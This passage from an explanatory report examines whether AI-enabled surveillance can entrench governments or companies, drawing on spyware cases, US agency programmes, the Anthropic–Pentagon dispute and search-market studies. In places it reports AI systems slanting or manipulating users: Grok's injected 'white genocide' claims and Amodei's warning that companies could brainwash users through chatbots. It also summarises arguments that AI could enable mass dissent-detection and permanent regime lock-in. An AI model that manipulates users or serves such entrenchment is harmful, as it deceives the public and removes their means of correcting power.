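| Panama, Ricardo Martinelli | Records of a 2012 purchase | His party's candidate lost in 2014 |
| Ghana, John Mahama | Trial of officials over the purchase | Lost in 2016 |
| Mexico, Enrique Peña Nieto | Official purchase records | His party lost the presidency in 2018 |
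| Poland, Law and Justice | Prosecutors' records | Won in 2019, lost in 2023 |
| Hungary, Viktor Orbán | Admission by a Fidesz politician | Won in 2022, lost in 2026 |
| Dubai, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum | English court ruling on hacking by his agents | Still in power |
| Saudi Arabia, ruling family | Press reports of a 2017 sale | Still in power |

All the governments that lost power faced elections the opposition could win, and the two that survived do not hold such elections nationally. The table therefore fits the simple explanation that elections matter and spyware makes no difference. India complicates this a little, because Narendra Modi has won two elections since the country bought Pegasus in 2017, as reported by *The New York Times*, though his party lost its parliamentary majority in the second. The Indian government has neither confirmed nor denied the purchase.

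The sample of known buyers is also biased toward governments that lost power, because a government that stays in power can keep its purchases secret. Polish prosecutors could count the targets because the people who had ordered the surveillance no longer controlled the files, and official Mexican documents came out under later governments. Governments may also buy spyware when they already feel threatened, in which case they would lose office more often than others even if the spyware helped them.

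Even with better data, the small number of regimes would make spyware's effect on their survival hard to detect. If each of the 44 autocracies on Feldstein and Kot's list faced the average 3.7% yearly chance of collapse, about 7.6 of them would fall within five years. If spyware halved that risk, about 3.9 would fall. The difference is less than four regimes, and chance alone would commonly move the first number up or down by two or three.

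Poland and Hungary show that buying spyware is not enough to make a government impossible to remove, though it may have kept either government in power for one election longer. The two cases are weak evidence about the effects of cheap mass surveillance, because Pegasus was used against only a few hundred people in Poland and both governments bought it before language models could read everyone else's messages.

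## Can surveillance entrench those in power in a democracy?

The governments of Poland and Hungary watched chosen opponents by hacking their phones. An elected government could watch far more people, including its opponents, using records it may lawfully collect or buy. It could entrench itself without cancelling elections. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way use the term "competitive authoritarianism" for countries where elections are real but the incumbent abuses the state's powers so much that the contest is unfair. Surveillance could push a democracy in that direction if officials used it to learn the opposition's plans, frighten people out of protesting or talking to journalists, or find offences for which to prosecute particular critics.

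### How ordinary policing could become political

Almost everyone breaks a minor law now and then, for example by speeding. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025), a summary of a longer law article, argues that cameras able to catch every such offence would give American police a lawful reason to arrest and search nearly anyone. Officials could then base their choice of whom to arrest on politics.

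Suppose 60,000 drivers in a city break a traffic law each year, 300 of them are active in the opposition, and the police can pursue 3,000 cases. If the police choose at random, they will fine about 15 of the activists. If they look up the activists first, they can fine all 300 and choose the other 2,700 at random. The number of cases stays the same and every charge is true, but an activist who breaks the law is more than 20 times as likely to be fined as another driver who does. Such targeting is hard to prove in court. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants who allege selective prosecution must offer evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before they can see the prosecutors' files.

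Tokson also argues that automation removes people who might refuse an order. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The soldiers did not fire on the staff and politicians who blocked their way, and one backed down when an opposition spokeswoman asked if he was ashamed. Armed robots would not hesitate, and an automated office would have fewer clerks who might leak documents. This concern is mostly about the future, because American police have only a few robots. Tokson also cites early evidence that surveillance reduces protest. That fits what Beraja and colleagues found in China, but their findings may not carry over to a country with independent courts and newspapers.

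Barez and colleagues think courts and legislatures offer only partial resistance to such abuse, because democracies have long relaxed their normal limits in matters of security. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts national security. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration ran a secret programme called Quiet Skies that picked out air travellers for extra scrutiny. Whistleblowers said in 2024 that air marshals had followed Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who had turned against her party. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, calling it politicised. Barez and colleagues take no position on whether AI is a central cause of the wider turn towards authoritarian politics. Their examples show that safeguards fail, but not that these failures have kept anyone in office.

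Some evidence suggests that surveillance makes people in democracies more cautious. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped by a fifth or more after Edward Snowden's disclosures. But reading about terrorism is not the same as opposing the government, and people may value protesting or voting enough to take a risk.

### What American agencies have done

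In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. Agencies have avoided this requirement by buying similar records from data brokers, companies that buy, combine and sell personal data. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency bought records of Americans' internet traffic, though not location data from phones it knew to be in the United States. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought phone location data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for such data, but it never became law.

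Immigration enforcement has the clearest examples of data fusion. Palantir built an app called ELITE for ICE. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) cites 404 Media's report that the app maps possible deportation targets, opens a file on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's address. Some of the addresses reportedly come from the federal health department. The tax agency gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people in August 2025, and a federal judge suspended the arrangement that November.

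These systems exist to find people for deportation, and most of those people are not political opponents. But the government has also used immigration powers against political speech. In 2025 it tried to deport foreign students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. At a trial that July, an ICE official testified that his team had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, most from Canary Mission, a private website that profiles critics of Israel. The team wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. In September, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment. The State Department reportedly also used AI to review students' posts, but officials relied heavily on the Canary Mission list to identify people.

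*The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas for the names behind accounts that criticised or tracked ICE. The department can issue these subpoenas without a judge's approval, and it withdrew some after the account holders went to court.

Police have used Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in connection with protests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained records of 12 million searches of Flock's network between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches, and in some of them officers named demonstrations against President Donald Trump. These searches made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the total, though the true number may be higher because officers often gave only a vague reason such as "investigation".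 Some of them may have concerned crimes such as vandalism.

### What critics fear

Critics on both left and right expect worse. *The Law Can’t Keep Up With Flock’s AI Surveillance* (2026), by Bondank-Harmon and Matthew Cavedon of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes an invented woman, Maria, who drives to a peaceful protest in Chicago. A plate reader recognises the pro-immigration slogan on her bumper sticker and alerts a central computer. Flock already lets police search for cars by their bumper stickers, but the automatic political alert is hypothetical, as is the FBI's network of AI personas in Ball's scenario.

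A presidential memorandum of September 2025 on domestic terrorism and political violence directs the Justice Department to investigate activists, civil society organisations and donors. Epstein, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, says its focus is the political left. He expects Palantir and Babel Street, another data company, to supply the tools to find the targets, and he thinks the government often goes on to do to citizens what it has done to foreigners. The subpoenas give this some support. The fear that the government will combine these databases to target donors or opposition campaigns goes well beyond the documented cases.

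The law would not clearly prevent those in power from using surveillance to entrench themselves. Schlott (2026), in *Dems and Republicans Unite Behind a Common Enemy*, finds no uniform national rules on who may search the data from Flock's number-plate cameras, and police departments keep the records for very different lengths of time. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search them. In a case described in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, an Oklahoma officer typed in a Californian number plate and got back about 50 records of where the car had been. A federal court held that this required a warrant, but another court has held that such a search does not. The law professor Orin Kerr argues that judges' only coherent options are to require a warrant every time or never to require one on public roads. If the rule depended on how many cameras a town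 had, police would stay just below the limit.

Public pressure has so far constrained Flock more than the courts have. People have damaged its cameras in about 36 states (Kuo, 2026, *Gouging the Eyes of Big Brother*). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the company on September 23, 2026, which prompted De Dora and Villegas Bravo to call for wider limits on private surveillance (2026, *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance*).

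### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of selected foreigners abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

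The FBI has misused this power in politically sensitive cases. In 2023 the government released an opinion by the court that supervises the programme, which showed that the FBI had searched the programme's data for 133 people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020, and for more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the donor search was looking for foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to it. There is no public evidence that anyone used the results against the campaign. Searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the FBI's new approval procedures into law. They rose to 7,413 in 2025.

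The law expired on June 12, 2026, after efforts to extend it "failed in bipartisan fashion" (Associated Press, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) links the collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked on mortgages, to temporarily run the office of the director of national intelligence. Collection continues because the court approved a one-year certification in March. The Brennan Center for Justice calculates that the certification will run until March 17, 2027.

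In mid-November Congress had not settled whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Intelligence officials warned that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad, and the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. EFF and more than 25 other groups want to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages and to stop agencies buying from data brokers. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act before the new Congress meets. He expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The episode suggests that entrenchment is harder in a democracy partly because a party that expects to be in opposition, or recently was, has a reason to limit how the government may use surveillance.

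### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for permission to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. American military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the military used it.

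The disagreement over surveillance was partly about what the law already forbids. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. If he was right, a promise to stick to lawful uses would already have ruled out such surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency might break no law by buying location records and having a model profile everyone near a protest. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule this out, but the Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations.

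On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts, or to force it to supply Claude without restrictions under a defence production law. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formalised the designation in early March under two laws.

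Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's main justification, argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said the company wanted a role in approving operations, because it had offered to consider exceptions if officials called for permission. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic answered that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that mission.

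Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with conflicting results. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on August 27. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it, two to one, on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's decision in detail.

| Issue | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
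|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A procurement law that dates from 2010 | A broader supply-chain law from 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone's manipulation of a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | At most a harmless error |
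| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The different laws explain part of the conflict, and the appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin pointed out that only days before calling Claude a threat, officials had considered treating it as essential to national security. On March 4, after the formal designation, Michael was still writing to Amodei that "we are very close here". The appeals judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could therefore change how it works, even with good intentions. Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

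Supporters of the Pentagon make a serious argument that elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for what the army does. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The ACLU and the Cato Institute backed Anthropic in court, as did retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the filings listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

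On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

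The dispute was about what the Pentagon might do with Claude, and it is not evidence that the Pentagon has used AI to watch Americans. It does support Dwarkesh Patel's doubt that suppliers' refusals can hold for long. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and under the appeals ruling a vendor that raises them risks losing its military business.

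### The public-safety case

Police have a good reason to want these tools. Police in the United States solve fewer than one in ten car thefts, and a network of cameras that recognises stolen cars would clearly help. Epstein accepts that some surveillance tools have valid police uses if proper limits apply.

The evidence that surveillance reduces crime is strongest for ordinary cameras. In a 2019 review of 40 years of studies, Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. In a randomised trial of police patrols with plate readers in two Virginia jurisdictions, published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found no reduction in crime. A later study in Charlotte, North Carolina, by Christopher Koper and Lum suggested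 that a large network may have helped police solve more car thefts and robberies. Plate readers therefore seem more useful for solving crimes than for deterring them. Flock claimed in 2024 that its technology helped solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, but this is much weaker evidence because it came from the company's own study, and an academic who had overseen the work later expressed concerns about it.

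Face recognition may do more to reduce crime. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and linked police use of the technology to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. The link could partly reflect other differences between cities, such as better police departments in those that adopted it. London's police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts among more than 3 million faces. Those numbers suggest the system is accurate enough to be useful, but they don't measure how much crime it prevented.

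The evidence on terrorism is harder to judge because much of it is secret. Ball recalls that after Snowden's leaks the NSA struggled to find a success to show Congress. Its best example was a case about an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab, which involved the bulk collection of phone records, a separate programme from Section 702. The 60% figure for the president's briefing is more impressive, but it measures how often officials use the intelligence, not how many attacks it stopped.

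Some limits on surveillance would preserve much of its benefit. A camera can check each passing plate against a list of stolen cars and delete every plate that does not match, and New Hampshire requires police to delete such records within three minutes. Detectives then cannot look up who drove past a robbery the previous day. For camera footage, Tokson would let police search only after a reported crime, at places or for people with an obvious connection to it, and perhaps only for serious crimes. He would also give civilian boards a say over how police use AI. Under these rules, officers could still investigate a shooting, but they could not lawfully start with a list of activists and look for offences.

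### Has surveillance decided an election?

Nobody has shown that AI-enabled mass surveillance has decided a national election or determined who succeeded a leader. The closest case is the hacking of the opposition's campaign before Poland's 2019 election, and the government behind the hacking lost the next election. In the United States, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, although the federal government they opposed ran the immigration and intelligence systems described above. That result is weak evidence that surveillance has no effect, because the president's party lost House seats in all but two midterm elections between 1946 and 2022. There is also no sign that officials turned these systems on Democratic campaigns.

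A small effect of surveillance on an election would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose a campaign has 2,000 volunteers who each talk to 70 voters, and every 14 conversations produce one extra vote, a common estimate from canvassing experiments. The volunteers win 10,000 votes. If fear of being watched keeps 5% of the volunteers at home, the campaign loses 500 votes. That would not matter in most elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. An incumbent could gain such an advantage without anyone proving it, but could not count on it to win.

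## Can surveillance entrench a company?

Several groups can end a company's dominance, even though it faces no elections. Rivals can offer something better, customers can leave, workers can strike or quit, and courts can order the company to change how it does business or to break up. A company becomes entrenched as these pressures weaken, and it would be locked in if none of them could end its dominance any more.

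Companies usually disappear faster than dictatorships. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that about half of any group disappeared within ten years, whatever their age or industry. That is nearly 7% a year, compared with 3.7% for authoritarian regimes. Many of these companies merged or were bought, though, so their businesses may have continued under other names.

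Surveillance could slow this turnover in three ways. Data about users could help a company improve its product faster than rivals can improve theirs. Monitoring workers could weaken their power to bargain or object. A government that uses a company's software for its own surveillance could find it too hard to stop using it.

### The data feedback loop

A search engine records what people type and which result they click. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and click the third, the software moves the third one up, and the next person gets a better answer. Better answers attract more people, whose clicks improve the answers again.

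Economists worry that this data feedback loop could leave a market with a single company. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva et al., 2025) summarises a model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller in which more data makes it cheaper to improve a product. If a smaller rival invents something better, the leader copies it at a lower cost and wins its users back. Investors foresee this and don't fund the rival, so the leader has little reason to keep improving.

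The advantage a company gains from extra data may level off as it collects more. Suppose a search engine with a million searches on record puts the right page first 40% of the time, and each tenfold increase in searches adds five percentage points. A leader with 10 billion searches gets 60% right and a newcomer with 10 million gets 45%, a gap of 15 points. When the newcomer reaches a billion, the gap is only five points, although the leader still has ten times as much data. Doubling the leader's data would add 1.5 points.

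But the benefit of more data levels off separately for each subject. Every search engine has plenty of data on "weather", while a small one may never have received a query about an obscure engine part. In one week's sample of 3.7 million different phrases searched on Google, Bing or both, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

Klein and colleagues tested whether more user data improves search results, using Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of user data, and outside assessors rated the results without knowing where they came from. More data improved the results a lot for rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic, and hardly at all for popular ones, where Cliqz was already about as good as Google.

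A larger company gains less from additional data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's records to estimate that people would click the top result in 24.8% of Bing searches, up from 23.5%, if Bing had access to Google's data. They consider this estimate more speculative than the rest of their study. The estimate is consistent with the Cliqz result, because Bing already has far more data than Cliqz had.

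A company can also partly make up for missing data over time. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studied a Chinese app that took some of its search suggestions from the country's leading search engine. In an experiment on 2.3 million users, the app cut off this source for a randomly chosen group for 108 days. Clicks on suggestions in that group were 8–9% lower in the first three weeks, but only about 4% lower in the last few, as the app collected more searches of its own.

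### Why people stay with Google

The loop also requires users to switch to the better product, and that step looks weak. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States and tracked their searches through a browser extension. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing when the payment ended and they had to choose again.

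The researchers offered another group $10 to switch to Bing for two days and gave no instructions after that. Two months later, those who had accepted still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Many said they preferred it, but 42% of those still using it said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy. The researchers also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some users. Bing's share fell by about three percentage points, which could be chance, although the data are also consistent with a fall of up to nine.

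Habit and unfamiliarity with rivals therefore protect Google more than its data do. Allcott and colleagues estimate that without these two effects, Bing's share of American desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, because most people prefer it. But habit and unfamiliarity would also protect a leader whose product had become worse, so a weak data feedback loop doesn't make a company easy to displace.

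### The case against Google

American courts have tested whether the law can undo this kind of position. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Mehta (2025) describes how contracts had helped keep the market from changing. Google paid Apple, phone makers and others more than $26 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine, and the contracts at issue covered about half of all American searches. Google's market share rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

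In September 2025 Judge Mehta imposed a six-year ban on exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its data with "qualified competitors". These competitors will get some records of how people use the search engine and one snapshot of part of its index, including web addresses and when Google last visited each page. Google does not have to hand over its advertising data. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because good engineering and other lawful conduct had also kept Google ahead. He also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, since a ban could badly hurt the companies that receive the money.

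The data sharing has been slow to start. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the order in the meantime. He refused the request in May as premature, because the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of competitors were "far from established" (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). The Justice Department has to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension (MLex, 2026). The government has appealed too, and wants to stop Google sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

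The European Union has gone further. SiliconANGLE's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals* (2026) describes an order of July 16 that covers search engines and chatbots with search features. Google must remove personal details, and recipients may use the data only to improve search. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that recipients will get daily records for five years at cost-based prices. Access should begin in January 2027, but Google has asked an EU court to suspend the order, citing privacy, according to The News International (2026). Competition and privacy conflict here, because sharing the data weakens one company's hold on a population's searches by giving copies to several others.

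If Allcott and colleagues are right, sharing data will barely change market shares. Klein and colleagues expect it to help small search engines with rare searches, but probably not enough to restore competition. Courts have been even more reluctant to break companies up. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up big technology companies. More than six years after the government sued Google, the company has lost its exclusive contracts but kept its lead.

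### Leaders that lost their lead

Other companies have lost their lead despite knowing a great deal about their users. In 2000 Yahoo, then one of the most visited websites in the world, hired the much smaller Google to supply its search results. Yahoo's value peaked at more than $100 billion that year, and Verizon bought its main business for about $4.5 billion in 2017. MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, but Facebook overtook it within three years.

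Facebook's owner, Meta, later faced a similar challenge from TikTok, a newcomer with no record of who Americans' friends were. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly, partly because people had moved so much time to TikTok and YouTube. The Federal Trade Commission has appealed, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

These examples show that data don't guarantee a company's survival, but they are famous failures and may not be typical. Yahoo and MySpace also declined before companies could learn as much from user data as they can now. Google's share of search, by contrast, has stayed near 90% for more than a decade.

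The market for AI models has been much less stable. Mehta found "constant jockeying for a lead in quality" in 2025, and in autumn 2026 the top place in independent rankings passed from Google to Anthropic within weeks. One reason may be that user data matter less for building these models than for search. Google considered using its search and click data in the first stage of training its Gemini models, but decided the benefit didn't justify it.

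Users switch chatbots more slowly than the quality rankings change. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, despite strong competition on quality. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations may also become harder to leave. The top-ranked companies have all come from the small group that can afford to train the best models, and that group could become entrenched even if no single member does.

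### Watching workers

Many employers use software to set tasks, record how fast people work and rate the results. Anna Milanez and colleagues at the OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 companies and reported in 2025 that 90% of the American managers said their company used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The figures include simple tools such as shift-scheduling software, so they overstate how many workers are closely monitored.

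Monitoring can shift bargaining power by making it cheaper to keep people working hard. Suppose slacking off is worth $20 a day to a worker, and a supervisor notices it one day in ten and fires the person. To deter slacking, the job has to be worth at least $200 more to the worker than their next-best option. If software catches it one day in two, $40 is enough, so the employer can pay less. Xu Xu made a similar argument that rulers have less reason to satisfy the public once they can identify their opponents.

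The measured effects of monitoring on workers' performance are mixed. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee found in 2015 that software for detecting staff theft in 392 American restaurants cut the theft it could identify by 22% and raised revenue by about 7%. But when Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers in 2022, they found no average improvement in performance and slightly more stress. Rivals can buy the same software, so it is unlikely to give a company a lasting lead.

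Monitoring could do more to entrench a company by weakening internal opposition. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Monitoring employees' messages could help managers find the organisers of such a protest early. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the supermarket chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores by how likely workers were to unionise. But better information does not always let managers prevent a union. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, where the company tracked their pace closely, voted to form one in 2022.

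### Governments that depend on a supplier

A police force that has used one company's platform for years has trained its officers on it and connected its records to it. Suppose moving to another supplier would cost $6 million. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to $2 million a year more than a rival before switching would save the police money. By switching, the police may also lose the links and notes officers have added to the old system.

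When the New York police left Palantir in 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that the department wanted its past analysis in a format its new system could read, and that Palantir refused because this would expose its intellectual property. The police left anyway. Denver replaced Flock Safety with another supplier in less than a year, and Chinese police replaced some American software after sanctions. Large national systems may be harder to replace. In 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

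Dependence also gives governments a reason to control their suppliers, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms. AI may reduce this dependence by making it cheaper to convert old records and rewrite software. It could also deepen it if officials come to rely on a model's judgments and no longer have staff who could do the work.

### AI companies' influence over their users

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has named AI companies themselves as a risk. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warns that they have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people and could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base". A company might do this to sway an election or to turn the public against a law that would restrict it.

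Online services influence what people see and choose. *An engine not a camera* (2024) measured how much Google could redirect visits to websites just by changing the order of its search results. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and reported in 2025 that talking with the models shifted people's political views, but that giving the models personal information added very little to the effect. This suggests that the danger comes mainly from how many people use a chatbot, and less from what the company knows about each of them.

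Crude manipulation of a chatbot is easy to notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A slight slant on a few subjects would be much harder to detect, especially if it varied between users. Competing chatbots offer some protection because people can compare their answers, but few do so routinely.

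### Companies and police

A company cannot arrest its critics or stop its customers from leaving, so surveillance alone gives it much less control over people than it gives a state. But a company can supply the police, and a government that relies on its tools may protect it from rivals and courts in return. Such relationships can benefit companies in other ways too. For example, Chinese face-recognition companies released more products after winning police contracts.

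However, the government usually remains the stronger partner. Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, had payment records on about a billion people when it prepared what would have been the world's largest share sale in November 2020. Its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks they stopped the sale.

The East India Company is a rare case of a company that acquired the powers of a state. It ruled much of India with its own army and courts, and kept them even after Parliament ended its trading monopolies. In 1858, after a large rebellion, the British government took over its territories and army.

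## Could AI surveillance make a regime impossible to remove?

The East India Company lost its territories because the British government was strong enough to take them. No higher authority can do this to a national government, so the question of permanent power mainly concerns states. Writers who think permanent power is possible argue that future AI could remove each of the causes that have brought regimes down. They rely little on the record of existing surveillance, and most treat surveillance as only one of the tools a ruler would need.

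### The case for lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument in a chapter he wrote for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He considered totalitarian regimes, which try to remake how people think and live as well as make them obey. The main ones did not last long, but Caplan concluded that they could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's own generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their hold on power was very secure even while their policies were starving millions of people. In Caplan's account, Soviet and Chinese rule softened later because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

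Caplan traced much of this unwillingness to the outside world. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then falls behind until a rival can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer, richer country to compare their own with, and its economy could stagnate without any rival overtaking it. In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan named two dangers: any technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards world government.

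*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that a regime could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stay in power. The paper assumes the existence of AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. A founder could then store detailed goals in artificial minds that can judge new situations, and hand all essential work to AI systems that share those goals. If the resulting institution also had uncontested military and economic power, the paper argues, it could defend itself for at least millions of years. The paper claims that this is feasible but says little about how likely anybody is to do it. The same methods could protect a democracy or a ban on certain weapons.

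Storing the goals relies on established engineering. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and a program keeps three copies and repairs any copy that disagrees with the other two. The file is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same year, a chance of about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance is about 0.001%. This works only if the copies fail independently, so they have to be far apart. Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure about the AI systems that would act on the goals, because these systems have to keep learning, which might change their goals. They propose remedies such as consulting a fresh copy of the original system on every important decision, or letting many copies vote.

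In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how cruel those people are willing to be. AI, he argues, would have no such limits. He imagines a powerful AI that reads billions of conversations, lists everyone who disagrees with the government even if they have never said so, and finds disloyal groups as they form. In his scenario, millions of armed drones could follow every citizen. The drones and the list of secret dissenters are predictions about future systems. Nobody has shown that software can infer loyalties that people carefully hide.

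### Uprisings and coups

Surveillance is most useful against uprisings. In *Will tech help totalitarians?*, Hanson (2021) assumes that governments fall when enough of the people who could fight them coordinate a rebellion. A regime can therefore protect itself by stopping people from telling each other that they would join one. In Kuran's terms, silencing the few who speak first could prevent the rest from finding out how many agree with them.

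Arresting organisers in advance works less well when one event angers many people at once, as the fire in Urumqi did in 2022. There may be no organisers to arrest, and the police may have only hours to respond. If the crowds are large enough, the outcome depends on whether the government has people willing to use force.

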